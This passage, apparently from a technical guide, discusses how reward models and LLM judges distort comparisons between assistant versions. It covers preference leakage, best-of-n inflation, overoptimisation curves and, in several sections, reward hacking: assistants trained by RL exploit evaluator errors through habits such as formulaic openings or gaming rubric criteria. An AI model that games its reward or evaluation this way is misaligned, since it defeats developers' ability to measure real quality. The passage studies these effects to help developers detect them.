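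They then trained their own Llama and Gemma reward models with identical data and settings. The two models differed in how they ranked words about relationships and words about achievement. With about 77,000 preference pairs, this gap narrowed early in training but never closed. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs, and even then a Qwen-based reward model still differed from the other two. These tests used single words, so they don't show how much the base model would affect a comparison of full chat replies.

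Here is an invented audit for the GPT-4o and Gemini example:

| Part of the reward model's history | Entry | Link to A's generator (GPT-4o) | Link to B's generator (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers of the preference replies | Several open models | None known | None known |
| Labeller | GPT-4 Turbo | Same family | None known |
| Base model | Llama 3.1 8B | None known | None known |

The only known link is to A's generator, so a narrow lead for A would be suspect. A lead for B would be more convincing than usual, because any leakage should favor A. An evaluator equally close to both generators might inflate both scores by similar amounts, which would have little effect on the ranking. Many entries will be "unknown" because model makers often don't disclose their training data. An unknown entry doesn't rule out a link.

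### Measuring preference leakage

Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as both generators and judges. Each model answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. They started from the pretrained versions because the makers might already have trained the chat versions on another model's outputs. The judges compared the fine-tuned copies in pairs on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard and the 805 of AlpacaEval 2.0.

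Take two generators, $i$ and $j$, and call the copy trained on a generator's answers its student. The two students compete against each other, and both generators act as judges. Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to generator $i$'s student, and $W_{ii}$ the win rate that the same student gets from its own generator. $W_{jj}$ and $W_{ji}$ are the corresponding win rates for generator $j$'s student. The preference leakage score compares the win rate each student gets from its own generator with its average over the two judges:

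$$\text{PLS}(i,j)=\frac12\left[\frac{W_{ii}-M_i}{M_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-M_j}{M_j}\right],\qquad M_i=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2},\quad M_j=\frac{W_{jj}+W_{ji}}{2}.$$

These are the results for the two Mistral students on AlpacaEval:

| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| Average | 45.95% | 54.05% |

Each student's win rate is 9.15 points higher with its own generator as judge than its average across the two judges. Dividing by the averages gives 9.15/45.95 = 19.9% and 9.15/54.05 = 16.9%, and the score is the mean of the two, 18.4%. When there are no ties and the students are closely matched, the score nearly equals the change in a student's win rate, in points, from one judge to the other. Here the change is 55.1 − 36.8 = 18.3 points, enough to reverse the winner.

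Both judges saw the same replies, so a difference in quality between the students can't by itself explain a positive score. But the score combines two judges and doesn't show which one is further from human opinion. The table gives the averages over the two sets of prompts, including later tests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Generators, also used as judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
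|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no leakage, meaning that swapping one judge for the other barely changed the result. This could also happen if both favoured the same student. The researchers had three people compare replies to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Relative to these human choices, Gemini favoured its own students most and Llama least. Gemini's preferences may account for much of the leakage in the first three rows.

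The exact percentages depend on the test. Rewording the judges' instructions raised the GPT-4o and Gemini score for Mistral on Arena-Hard from 28.7% to 38.7% but lowered it on AlpacaEval from 18.4% to 16.5%.

### How close the relationship has to be

Li and colleagues ran further tests on the pair with the 23.6% score, the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Condition | Average leakage score |
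|---|---|
| The judge wrote the training answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them, for the same prompts | 19.3% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them, for different prompts | 22.3% |
| The judge comes from the same family and series as the generator | 8.9% |
| The judge comes from the same family but a different series | 2.8% |
| The judge only chose between replies, for preference training | 5.2% |
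| The judge's answers served only as examples in the prompt | −2.7% |

The second and third rows show why it is useful to trace a generator's own history. Most of the leakage remained even with an intermediate Mistral model between the judge and the final student. A developer who recorded the source of the dialogues only as "an open Mistral model" would miss its link to the judge.

In the two family conditions, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash still wrote the data. The same-series judges were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the different-series judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The drop in the leakage score to 2.8% with the different-series judges suggests that a shared brand name alone produces little leakage. However, these judges were also older and weaker. If they made more random errors, their win rates would move towards 50%, which would lower the leakage score even if their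 preferences were just as strong.

The gap between 23.6% for supervised fine-tuning and 5.2% for preference training also has more than one possible cause. In supervised fine-tuning, the students learned to reproduce the generator's text. In preference training, they started from human-written conversations, and GPT-4o or Gemini only chose the better of two replies to each prompt. The second figure may therefore be smaller because the students saw little of the generator's own text. A developer who uses preference training on replies that the generator wrote shouldn't take reassurance from it.

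Leakage grew with the generator's share of the training data, and the researchers found no safe threshold when they mixed its answers with text from people or other models. Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions and higher on programming and writing, where judging is more subjective. Smaller students tended to show more leakage. The Qwen 3 student with 0.6 billion parameters scored 31.8%, compared with 25.6% for the one with 14 billion. The researchers suspect that small models mainly learn the features that recur most often, such as formatting.

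All these results come from LLM judges. The study did not test any trained reward models, so its percentages are not estimates of how much one would favour copy A.

### Removing style and correcting the judge

To find out what caused the preference, Li and colleagues had Qwen 3 8B rewrite the students' replies before they were judged. Each rewrite was meant to remove one kind of feature while keeping the content. Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5 as a judge because the older model was no longer available.

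| Replies | GPT and Gemini | Llama and Gemini | GPT and Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 18.8% | 2.3% |
| Style removed | 9.0% | 14.6% | 3.3% |
| Format removed | 9.8% | 14.5% | 1.9% |
| Wording changed | 11.2% | 18.2% | 2.4% |

Removing style or format cut the leakage score nearly in half for the GPT and Gemini pair, but by less than a quarter for the Llama and Gemini pair. For GPT and Gemini, the three reductions add up to 22.5 points, more than the original score, so removing one feature probably altered the others too. The rewriting may also have given all the replies some of Qwen's style. A developer can still use neutral rewrites as a check. If they greatly reduce A's lead, much of that lead came from presentation. The check doesn't determine whether presentation should count, since people also value a clear layout.

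The researchers also tried to correct the judge itself, using pairs of replies that people had already compared. GPT-4 was the judge, and one reply in each pair came from a related model such as Vicuna or Alpaca. They measured error bias:

$$\text{error bias}=\frac{\text{pairs where people chose the other reply but the judge chose the related one}}{\text{all pairs where people chose the other reply}}-\frac{\text{pairs where people chose the related reply but the judge chose the other}}{\text{all pairs where people chose the related reply}}.$$

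This is the difference between the evaluator's two error rates. In an even match, it shifts the related assistant's win rate by half its size, so the uncorrected value of 17.8 points would raise that rate from 50% to 58.9%.

| Method | Error bias |
|---|---|
| No correction | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge against favouring its own outputs | 18.3 |
| Having the judge reason step by step | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing the text | 18.7 |
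| Subtracting one overall bias estimate | 20.7 |
| Subtracting a bias estimate fitted to similar cases | 7.3 |

The best method, contextual calibration, estimates the judge's bias from similar held-out examples and adjusts each new verdict for it. This still leaves 7.3 points of bias, which would add 3.7 points to the related assistant's win rate in an even match. The method also needs an extra labelled set, and a developer who has human labels for A and B can use them to correct the win rate directly. Telling the judge to be impartial did not help.

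### Evidence on trained reward models

Fein and colleagues tested five trained reward models, four of them recent and one older. They wanted to know whether replies typical of a particular language model get higher scores. For a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$, they calculated how predictable the reply was to model $m$:

$$s_m(y\mid x)=\frac{\log P_m(y\mid x)}{\text{length of }y\text{ in bytes}}.$$

They divided by bytes because models split text into tokens differently. Some replies are easy for every model to predict, so the researchers subtracted the median over the other models in a panel of ten:

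$$\Delta s_m(x,y)=s_m(y\mid x)-\operatorname{median}_{p\neq m}\,s_p(y\mid x).$$

A positive value means the reply is unusually typical of model $m$. The researchers computed the rank correlation between this value and the reward score over 4,800 replies that 24 language models wrote to real users' prompts. The table shows five of the ten panel models, and the last row gives the mean absolute correlation over all ten.

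| Reply typical of | AllenAI, Llama 8B | Skywork, Llama 8B | Skywork, Qwen3 8B | Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | OpenAssistant, DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.01 | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.12 | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
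| Average size, all ten | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance it accounts for. The average correlation of about 0.1 accounts for only about 1% of the variance in the ranking of scores, and the stronger correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 account for 4% to 16%.

Even a small effect can matter when it favours the same copy on every prompt. Suppose A's replies are one standard deviation more typical of the favoured model than B's, the replies are otherwise equally good, and scores are roughly normal and independent. If the correlation reflects a real bias, A would win about 53% of prompts at a correlation of 0.1 and about 60% at 0.37. The smaller advantage would matter only in a close comparison, but the larger one could easily make the wrong copy win.

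The correlation may not be all bias, though. The measure doesn't control for quality, and replies typical of Qwen 2.5 7B may be better than those typical of Llama 2 7B, an older model. The analysis also pools replies to different prompts, even though scores have no common zero across prompts, so some of the correlation could come from the kinds of prompts involved.

The pattern doesn't follow the base model in any simple way. For all five reward models, including the two built on Llama, the strongest positive correlation was with text typical of Qwen 2.5 7B. The two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models, built on Llama and Qwen3, have nearly the same correlations with text typical of Llama 3.1 8B. Their shared training method and preference data may matter more here than their different base models. A different base model therefore doesn't make an evaluator independent, but the developer should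 still record the base model because Malik and colleagues found a slight lean towards the base model's own replies.

Neither study trained assistants on dialogues from different generators and then scored them with both related and unrelated reward models. That experiment would directly measure how much leakage affects a comparison like the one between copies A and B.

### Favouring one's own is not universal

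A judge that prefers its own family's replies may do so because they are better. To separate bias from quality, Awuni and colleagues kept the family being judged fixed and changed the judge. Qwen's replies got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, while Yi's got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others, so both judges favoured their own family by 7.6 points. The figure was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. Comparing how each judge treats its own family with how it treats the others would be misleading here. It makes Qwen appear biased by 16.0 points and Yi not at all, because Qwen's replies were the strongest in the test and Yi's the weakest.

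Other studies find no consistent effect. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) re-examined four earlier experiments on judges that compare their own replies with a rival's. In cases where the judge's own reply was worse, it replaced that reply with one from another model that was also worse than the rival's. If the judge chose the substitute as often as it had chosen its own reply, its original mistake was not due to favouring itself.

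About half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance under this test, and 44% of the experiments showed no self-preference or the reverse. On AlpacaEval, Gemma 2 9B chose its own inferior replies 22.9 points more often than the substitutes, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so 4.9 points more often. The smallest Qwen models did not choose their own more often. On a reading test, Qwen 2.5 7B favoured the substitutes by 6.5 points.

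*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) likewise reports no significant self-preference across ten judges after controlling for quality, though the judges differed widely. These experiments tested how judges score their own replies, not the replies of assistants trained on their outputs, and included no trained reward models. They still show that a link found in the audit is a reason to test the evaluator rather than subtract a standard amount from A's score.

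### A two-by-two test

The developer can test for leakage by having two evaluators score the same replies from A and B. The second evaluator should have a different base model, preference data and labeller from the first, and preferably no link to either generator. Win rates are better than average scores for this comparison, because different reward models use different scales.

In the invented results below, the first evaluator has a link to A's generator and the second has no known link to either.

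| A's win rate, linked evaluator | A's win rate, unlinked evaluator | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 61% | A leads, with no sign of leakage |
| 66% | 55% | A probably leads, but the size of the lead is uncertain |
| 58% | 44% | No clear winner without human labels |
| 54% | 63% | A leads, and leakage doesn't explain it |
| 41% | 42% | B leads despite the link to A |

Before interpreting a gap between the evaluators, the developer should check that it isn't due to chance. With 500 prompts and evaluators that disagree on 30% of them, the difference between their win rates has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The 11-point gap in the second row would be too large to attribute to the choice of prompts.

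The disagreement between the evaluators could still come from a difference in accuracy instead of leakage. If people prefer A on 65% of prompts, an evaluator that gets a random 30% of pairs wrong will pick A on only 56%. Such errors can't explain a clear reversal like the one in the third row. Leakage could, but so could another difference in what the evaluators favor, such as longer replies. If the audit finds no link for either evaluator, such a difference becomes the more likely explanation.

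Sometimes the only available second evaluator is related to B's generator. If both evaluators still choose the same copy, the result is fairly convincing, because one of them has chosen against its likely bias. If each chooses the copy trained on dialogues from its related generator, averaging the two win rates gives the right answer only when the biases are equally strong. GPT-4o and Gemini each preferred their own Mistral student, and the average win rate for GPT-4o's student was 46%. The human comparisons suggested that Gemini was the more biased judge, so the true win rate of GPT-4o's student may well have been higher.

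Even unrelated evaluators can share mistakes, as many of those in *JuStRank* did. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), LLM judges tended to disagree with human voters on the same comparisons, and a majority vote of five judges did no better than the best single one. The paper also cites an analysis in which, when twelve judges all chose the same reply, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. If A's lead is small, the developer should have people compare a random sample of the replies even when both evaluators choose A.

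## Checking whether the evaluator also selected the data or trained the assistant

An evaluator with no link to either generator can still be unfit to compare copies A and B if the developer used it to make one of them. Suppose a reward model scored the synthetic dialogues for training A, and the developer kept only those above a cutoff. A then learned from some good dialogues and some that the reward model overrated. If the same reward model scores both copies, A gets a higher score than it deserves because it learned from the overrated dialogues.

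The same thing happens when the reward model picked each reply in the dialogues from several candidates, or supplied the reward in reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues used one reward model for both purposes when they built ALMoST, and sensibly used people and an LLM judge for the evaluation.

### The best of sixteen replies

A simple model gives the size of the effect. Suppose a reply's score is $S = Q + E$, where $Q$ is its true quality and $E$ is the reward model's error. Across replies to one prompt, $Q$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. This reward model is fairly good, since it would order 75% of random pairs of replies correctly.

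The scores have variance 2, so their standard deviation is 1.41. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so the best of 16 replies has an expected score of 1.41 × 1.77 = 2.50. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of a score is quality when the error is independent noise. With both means at zero it reduces to

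$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S=s]=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Q)}{\operatorname{Var}(Q)+\operatorname{Var}(E)}\,s=\frac{s}{2}.$$

A score of 2.50 therefore consists of 1.25 of quality and 1.25 of error. A second evaluator whose errors are independent of the first's would score the same reply 1.25 on average, because the selection did not favour replies that the second evaluator overrates.

*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the overestimate directly as $\sqrt{V(1-\lambda)}\,m_n$. Here $V$ is the variance of the error, $\lambda$ is the share of the scores' variance that comes from quality, and $m_n$ is the expected largest of $n$ standard normal draws. The overestimate grows with the number of candidates:

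| Candidates per prompt | Score from the selecting reward model | True quality, and score from an independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 |

Selecting from 16 candidates with this reward model improved the data by 1.25, compared with 1.77 for a perfect reward model. But this reward model's scores are biased toward the replies it selected. Suppose a second, equally good reward model with independent errors picked B's replies, also from 16 candidates. The two sets of dialogues would be equally good, but the first reward model would score A's reply higher on about 80% of prompts.

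If one reward model picked the replies for both sets, the overestimates cancel only if it selected equally strongly for both. With 16 candidates for A and 4 for B, A's replies would score 1.04 higher than B's but be only 0.52 better. Discarding the lower-scoring half of a dataset selects less strongly and leaves an average score of 1.13 and an average quality of 0.56.

Choosing among finished versions of an assistant has a similar effect. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that makes a model worse by one standard error of the test. If the developer accepts the change only when the test shows an improvement, the accepted result overstates the true effect by 1.53 standard errors on average. With a standard error of one point, an accepted change that lowers the true score by one point would appear to raise it by about half a point on average. Retesting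 the chosen version on new prompts removes error due to chance in the first test, but not errors that the reward model makes on every set of prompts.

### What the assistant inherits

The 2.50 describes the training replies, but the developer scores new replies that the assistant writes to other prompts. How much of the overestimate carries over to those replies depends on the source of the errors. Some errors come from a feature of a single reply, such as a lucky turn of phrase, which the assistant is unlikely to repeat. Others come from a habit that recurs across the kept replies, such as a certain kind of opening. Fine-tuning teaches the assistant that habit along with the rest of the style, so these errors carry over to the new replies.

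Suppose such habits account for 40% of the error variance. The score of 2.50 then consists of 1.25 from quality, 0.50 from habits and 0.75 from one-off errors. If the assistant learned all of the quality and all of the habits, the selecting reward model would score its new replies at 1.75 and an independent evaluator would score them at 1.25. In practice, the assistant would learn only part of each. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a classifier could usually identify which generator's data an assistant had been trained on, which suggests that habits transfer easily.

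Reinforcement learning probably leaves a larger share of lasting errors. The assistant repeatedly tries replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so it tends to keep habits that raise the score on many prompts.

### When two reward models share errors

Reward models with independent errors are hard to find. If the errors of two equally accurate reward models have a correlation of $\rho$, the second scores the best of 16 replies, as chosen by the first, at $1.25(1+\rho)$. With $\rho=0.5$ that is 1.88, so half of the overestimate remains after changing the evaluator.

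In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested what makes reward models share errors. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, that differed only in their random seeds. They then trained five reward models from each copy on the same human preferences, again with different seeds. The 25 reward models at each size scored almost the same on ordinary tests. At the largest size, their accuracy on held-out dialogue preferences averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

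The differences appeared when one reward model picked the best of up to 32 replies. It gave its picks higher scores than the other reward models did. Reward models from the same pretrained copy scored those picks lower, and reward models from other copies scored them clearly lower than that. This gap persisted in the larger models. When choosing from 16 replies, two reward models from different pretrained copies picked different ones more than half the time.

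Retraining a reward model with a new fine-tuning seed doesn't produce an independent evaluator. Combining the scores of five reward models made training more robust, especially when they were fine-tuned from separately pretrained models. But assistants could still exploit errors that all five shared, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats.

### Filtering in practice

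The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes an assistant for which NVIDIA used one reward model for nearly every purpose. Over 98% of the data for fine-tuning and preference training was synthetic. A language model wrote three-turn dialogues by alternating between the user and assistant roles. The reward model scored these dialogues, and NVIDIA discarded those below a threshold.

The reward model also ranked candidate replies to make preference pairs. An LLM judge had done this in earlier rounds, but NVIDIA switched after the reward model chose correctly on 87% of the hardest chat pairs in RewardBench, compared with 54% for the judge. In the last stage of training, the assistant learned from how far apart the replies' rewards were, as well as which reply scored higher. The reward model and the assistant also had the same base model.

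NVIDIA graded the finished assistant with outside benchmarks and with trained annotators, who rated replies to 136 prompts. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the score rose from 7.90 to 8.22 over the last stage of training. Training on a reward model's scores can therefore also raise the score from a different evaluator.

A cutoff can also change the mix of prompts. In the same report, one model's replies to synthetic prompts averaged higher helpfulness scores than its replies to real users' prompts, which NVIDIA attributed to the synthetic prompts being easier. A single cutoff for both would discard more of the harder examples. A developer can avoid this by ranking several replies to each prompt and keeping the best.

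NeMo Curator, a toolkit for preparing datasets, now has a built-in step for this kind of filtering. Its documentation page, NVIDIA's *Reward Models*, still includes the 2024 Nemotron model in a list of reward models that return separate scores for up to five qualities: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. If a developer has filtered on the helpfulness score, the correctness score may not be safe for evaluation, because both come from the same network and may share errors.

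### Two preference models from one dataset

*Overoptimisation* occurs when selection or training raises a reward model's score while real quality stalls or falls. Bai, Jones and colleagues tested for this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) by splitting Anthropic's human comparisons in half and training a preference model on each half. One preference model supplied the reward for reinforcement learning, and the other only scored the assistant during training.

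The two preference models' scores agreed at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, the model that supplied the reward gave a higher average score. Larger preference models were more robust than smaller ones. The researchers called the test inconclusive because both preference models might fail in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues add that both were built from base models with the same pretraining data, so the gap between their scores may understate how much the model that supplied the reward overrated the assistant.

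*Dataset Featurization* (2025) repeats the split with best-of-n selection instead of reinforcement learning. The two preference models diverged only at high values of n on Anthropic's dialogue data, but starting at about n = 4 on SHP, another preference dataset. A value of n that is safe for one reward model may therefore be too high for another.

### The gold-model experiments

A second preference model can show that it disagrees with the first, but not how good the replies truly are. Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this problem by treating the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true quality. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised an assistant against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

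The proxy's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. The researchers described the gold score as a function of $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the assistant's replies have moved from those of the starting model. The fitted curves for best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning are

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

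The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly further optimisation reduces it. For best-of-n, the divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$ and the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the gain peaks at 1.0 with about 150 candidates and drops to 0.75 with about 22,000. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

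The "quality plus noise" model can't produce this fall, because in that model a higher score always means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. A pattern that correlates with quality in ordinary replies may no longer do so in extreme ones. Best-of-16 selection changes the assistant only slightly, so the noise model may be fairly accurate there, but long reinforcement learning can do more harm than the noise model predicts.

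Larger proxies and more preference data both helped. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured the benefit of data with newer models. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained Qwen3 proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n selection could reach with up to 8,192 candidates. This peak grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. That term rises by only about 40% over the range tested, so collecting more preference data is a slow way to make a reward model safe to optimise.

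Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the curve Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fits assistants trained directly on preference pairs, when GPT-4 judges quality. If an assistant was trained directly on the same pairs as the evaluator, the developer should treat that evaluator as if it had supplied the reward.

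### Evolving penalties

In the gold-model experiments, both the ground truth and the proxy were reward models. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (October 2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues used two reward models trained on human preferences, one on clinical psychologists' choices between counselling replies and the other on readers' choices between stories. For each task, they trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 assistant by reinforcement learning for 200 steps.

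They trained one version on the reward model's score alone. For the other, a language model inspected a sample of replies every five steps and wrote a penalty for any bad habit that the reward model seemed to encourage. An LLM judge then checked every reply and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each penalty that applied.

The independent measures were benchmarks with LLM judges. MindEval rates conversations with simulated patients from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing rates stories from 0 to 100. The late scores below are averages over checkpoints from steps 150 to 200.

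| Task and training reward | Late reward-model score | Best benchmark score | Late benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 1.00 | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 0.92 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 12.19 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Stories, with penalties | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

In both tasks, the reward model ranks the two assistants in the opposite order to the benchmark. Scoring both assistants with the same reward model does not guarantee a fair comparison, because both had trained on it and the one that exploited its errors more got the higher score. In counselling, for example, the share of replies opening with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60% when the reward model was the only reward.

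GLM 5.2, the language model that wrote the penalties, also judged the benchmark conversations, so Baldo and colleagues had two other language models rate the same counselling conversations. In all three judges' ratings, the assistant without penalties peaked and then declined, and the one with penalties was ahead by 0.45, 0.46 and 0.64 points late in training. This is good evidence that the result is not due to a quirk of one judge, though all three applied the same five criteria and none was a person.

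The researchers also had the assistant write up to four replies to a simulated patient, with the average score as the reward. The MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward-model score kept rising. Some of the same habits appeared, even though the reward model's input included the assistant's earlier replies, which might have exposed a repeated trick.

Repairing the reward model didn't help much either. The original training set had about 30,000 pairs, and the researchers added about 15,000 more that taught the model to reject the habits they had found. Its test accuracy rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%, and a new assistant trained on it still overoptimised, mostly through different habits. Correcting the known faults of a reward model already used in training is therefore not enough to make it a fair evaluator.

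### Choosing a held-out evaluator

The developer should set aside at least one evaluator before generating any dialogues, and keep it out of filtering, training and checkpoint selection. How much protection it gives depends on what it shares with the reward model used for those steps.

| Evaluator for the final comparison | What it corrects | What it may leave uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| The same reward model on new prompts | Luck with the first prompts | All of its systematic errors |
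| Same base model, separate preference data | Accidents of the first preference sample | Errors from the base model and from annotators' shared tastes |
| Different base model, same preference data | Errors from the first base model | Errors in the labels and gaps in the data |
| Different base model, data and labellers | Most errors specific to the first reward model | Biases common to most evaluators |

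Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) used a separate evaluator in *West-of-N*, a study of how to train reward models. Their method samples 64 replies to a prompt, has a preference model pick the best and the worst, and adds that pair to the reward model's training data. The researchers argue against measuring the result with the reward model being optimised. Instead, they trained a rater on held-out human comparisons and used GPT-4 as an additional judge.

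On a summarisation dataset, the held-out rater compared each reward model's pick from 64 replies with an ordinary reply. It scored the pick higher 85.2% of the time for the original reward model and 90.4% for the one trained with the extra pairs. Because the rater was trained on separate labels, it couldn't reward errors that came from chance patterns in the reward models' training sample. But its labels came from the same dataset, and it was a T5 model like the reward models in that experiment, so it may have shared other errors with them. GPT-4 provides a check from outside the T5 family.

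Separate data is a limited safeguard because two models can make the same mistake without sharing data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which an analyst splits the data and fits a model that is accurate on average. The model recommends an option with a real outcome of zero, but predicts a result close to the best achievable. Because the model has the wrong form, a second sample leads to the same mistake. Similarly, two reward models that both lack some ability, such as checking a citation, would overrate the same replies even if they were trained on different data.

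Evaluators can also share instructions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested LLM judges that score replies against a written list of criteria. One judge supplied the reward, and a panel of three stronger judges from different companies checked its verdicts. When GPT-4o mini supplied the reward for medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria it had newly marked as met early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

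Even the stronger judge preferred the trained assistant when it used the list and the original model when it didn't. The trained assistant covered more of the listed points but was less accurate and less concise. A panel that applies the same list as the training judge can't correct for what the list omits.

To see whether filtering has distorted a comparison, the developer can train a third copy on A's dialogues without the filter. Suppose the filtering reward model prefers A to this copy on 66% of prompts and a held-out evaluator prefers A on 55%. The filter probably helped, but part of the 66% may reflect errors that A inherited from the reward model. The gap could also arise because the held-out evaluator is less accurate.

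The developer also needs to check the held-out evaluator against people's comparisons of replies from the finished copies A and B. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Bias Substitution* that scores on a fixed set of replies can't show whether a correction has removed a reward model's bias or shifted it to another feature. They therefore recommend also testing on replies produced by optimising against the corrected reward model. If the developer chooses the copies' replies at random, people's judgments can also be used to correct the win rate, even when the only available evaluator is the one that filtered the data.

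## Checking for length, format, confidence and agreement with the user

An evaluator that is unrelated to either generator and played no part in making A or B can still favour one of them for a superficial habit. Copy A may have learned to write longer answers, use more lists, sound more certain or agree more readily with the user. Many evaluators reward these same habits, so switching evaluators may not help. The developer needs to measure how each habit affects the evaluator's judgements and how much the two copies differ in it.

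### How a habit enters the score

When a feature of the replies predicts annotators' choices, training on those choices tends to raise the score of replies that have it. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, counted such features in 2,500 pairs from the preference data used to train four open reward models. When only one of the two replies used list-style formatting, annotators chose the formatted reply 65.5% of the time. A network given only this feature would minimise its loss by scoring the formatted reply ln(0.655/0.345) = 0.64 higher. Part of that bonus may be justified, because careful answers may contain more lists, but the network can also give it to an answer that a list makes worse.

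To isolate each feature, the researchers had a language model rewrite replies to exaggerate it, then rewrite them again to remove it. Both versions were therefore model rewrites and differed mainly in that feature. For each of five features, three people, four reward models and three LLM judges compared the two versions of 100 replies. The reward models and judges disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. On average, the features correlated at 0.36 with a reward model's choices and at −0.12 with people's.

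A developer can run this test on any evaluator. The useful figure is the gap between how often the evaluator prefers the exaggerated version and how often people do, since people may sometimes have good reason to prefer it.

### Length

Longer replies often contain more useful detail, so length helps predict what annotators choose, as it did in the human data that Kim and colleagues used.

Synthetic dialogue may be wordier than human conversation. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (Bunzeck and Padovani, 2026) compared GPT-4's simulated conversations with transcripts of real ones. GPT-4's turns were much longer. Outside the youngest age group, under 5% of them were fragments without a predicate, compared with 31% to 46% in the transcripts. People don't type the way they speak, so these findings are only an analogy for chat.

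Simulated chatbot users are wordy too. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, found that real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while general language models prompted to pursue the same tasks wrote between 309 and 2,102. A simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages wrote 90. Long requests may draw long replies, but the length of the assistant's turns matters more, and the developer can count the words in those turns in each dataset.

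A test for length bias has to hold quality fixed while length varies. Fein and colleagues did this with school mathematics problems. For each problem, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a correct solution, averaging 171 words, and an incorrect one, averaging 184. The same model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words while keeping the answer. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct solution is the original or the expanded version.

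| Reward model | Short correct solution wins | Long correct solution wins | Long correct solution wins, after linear correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
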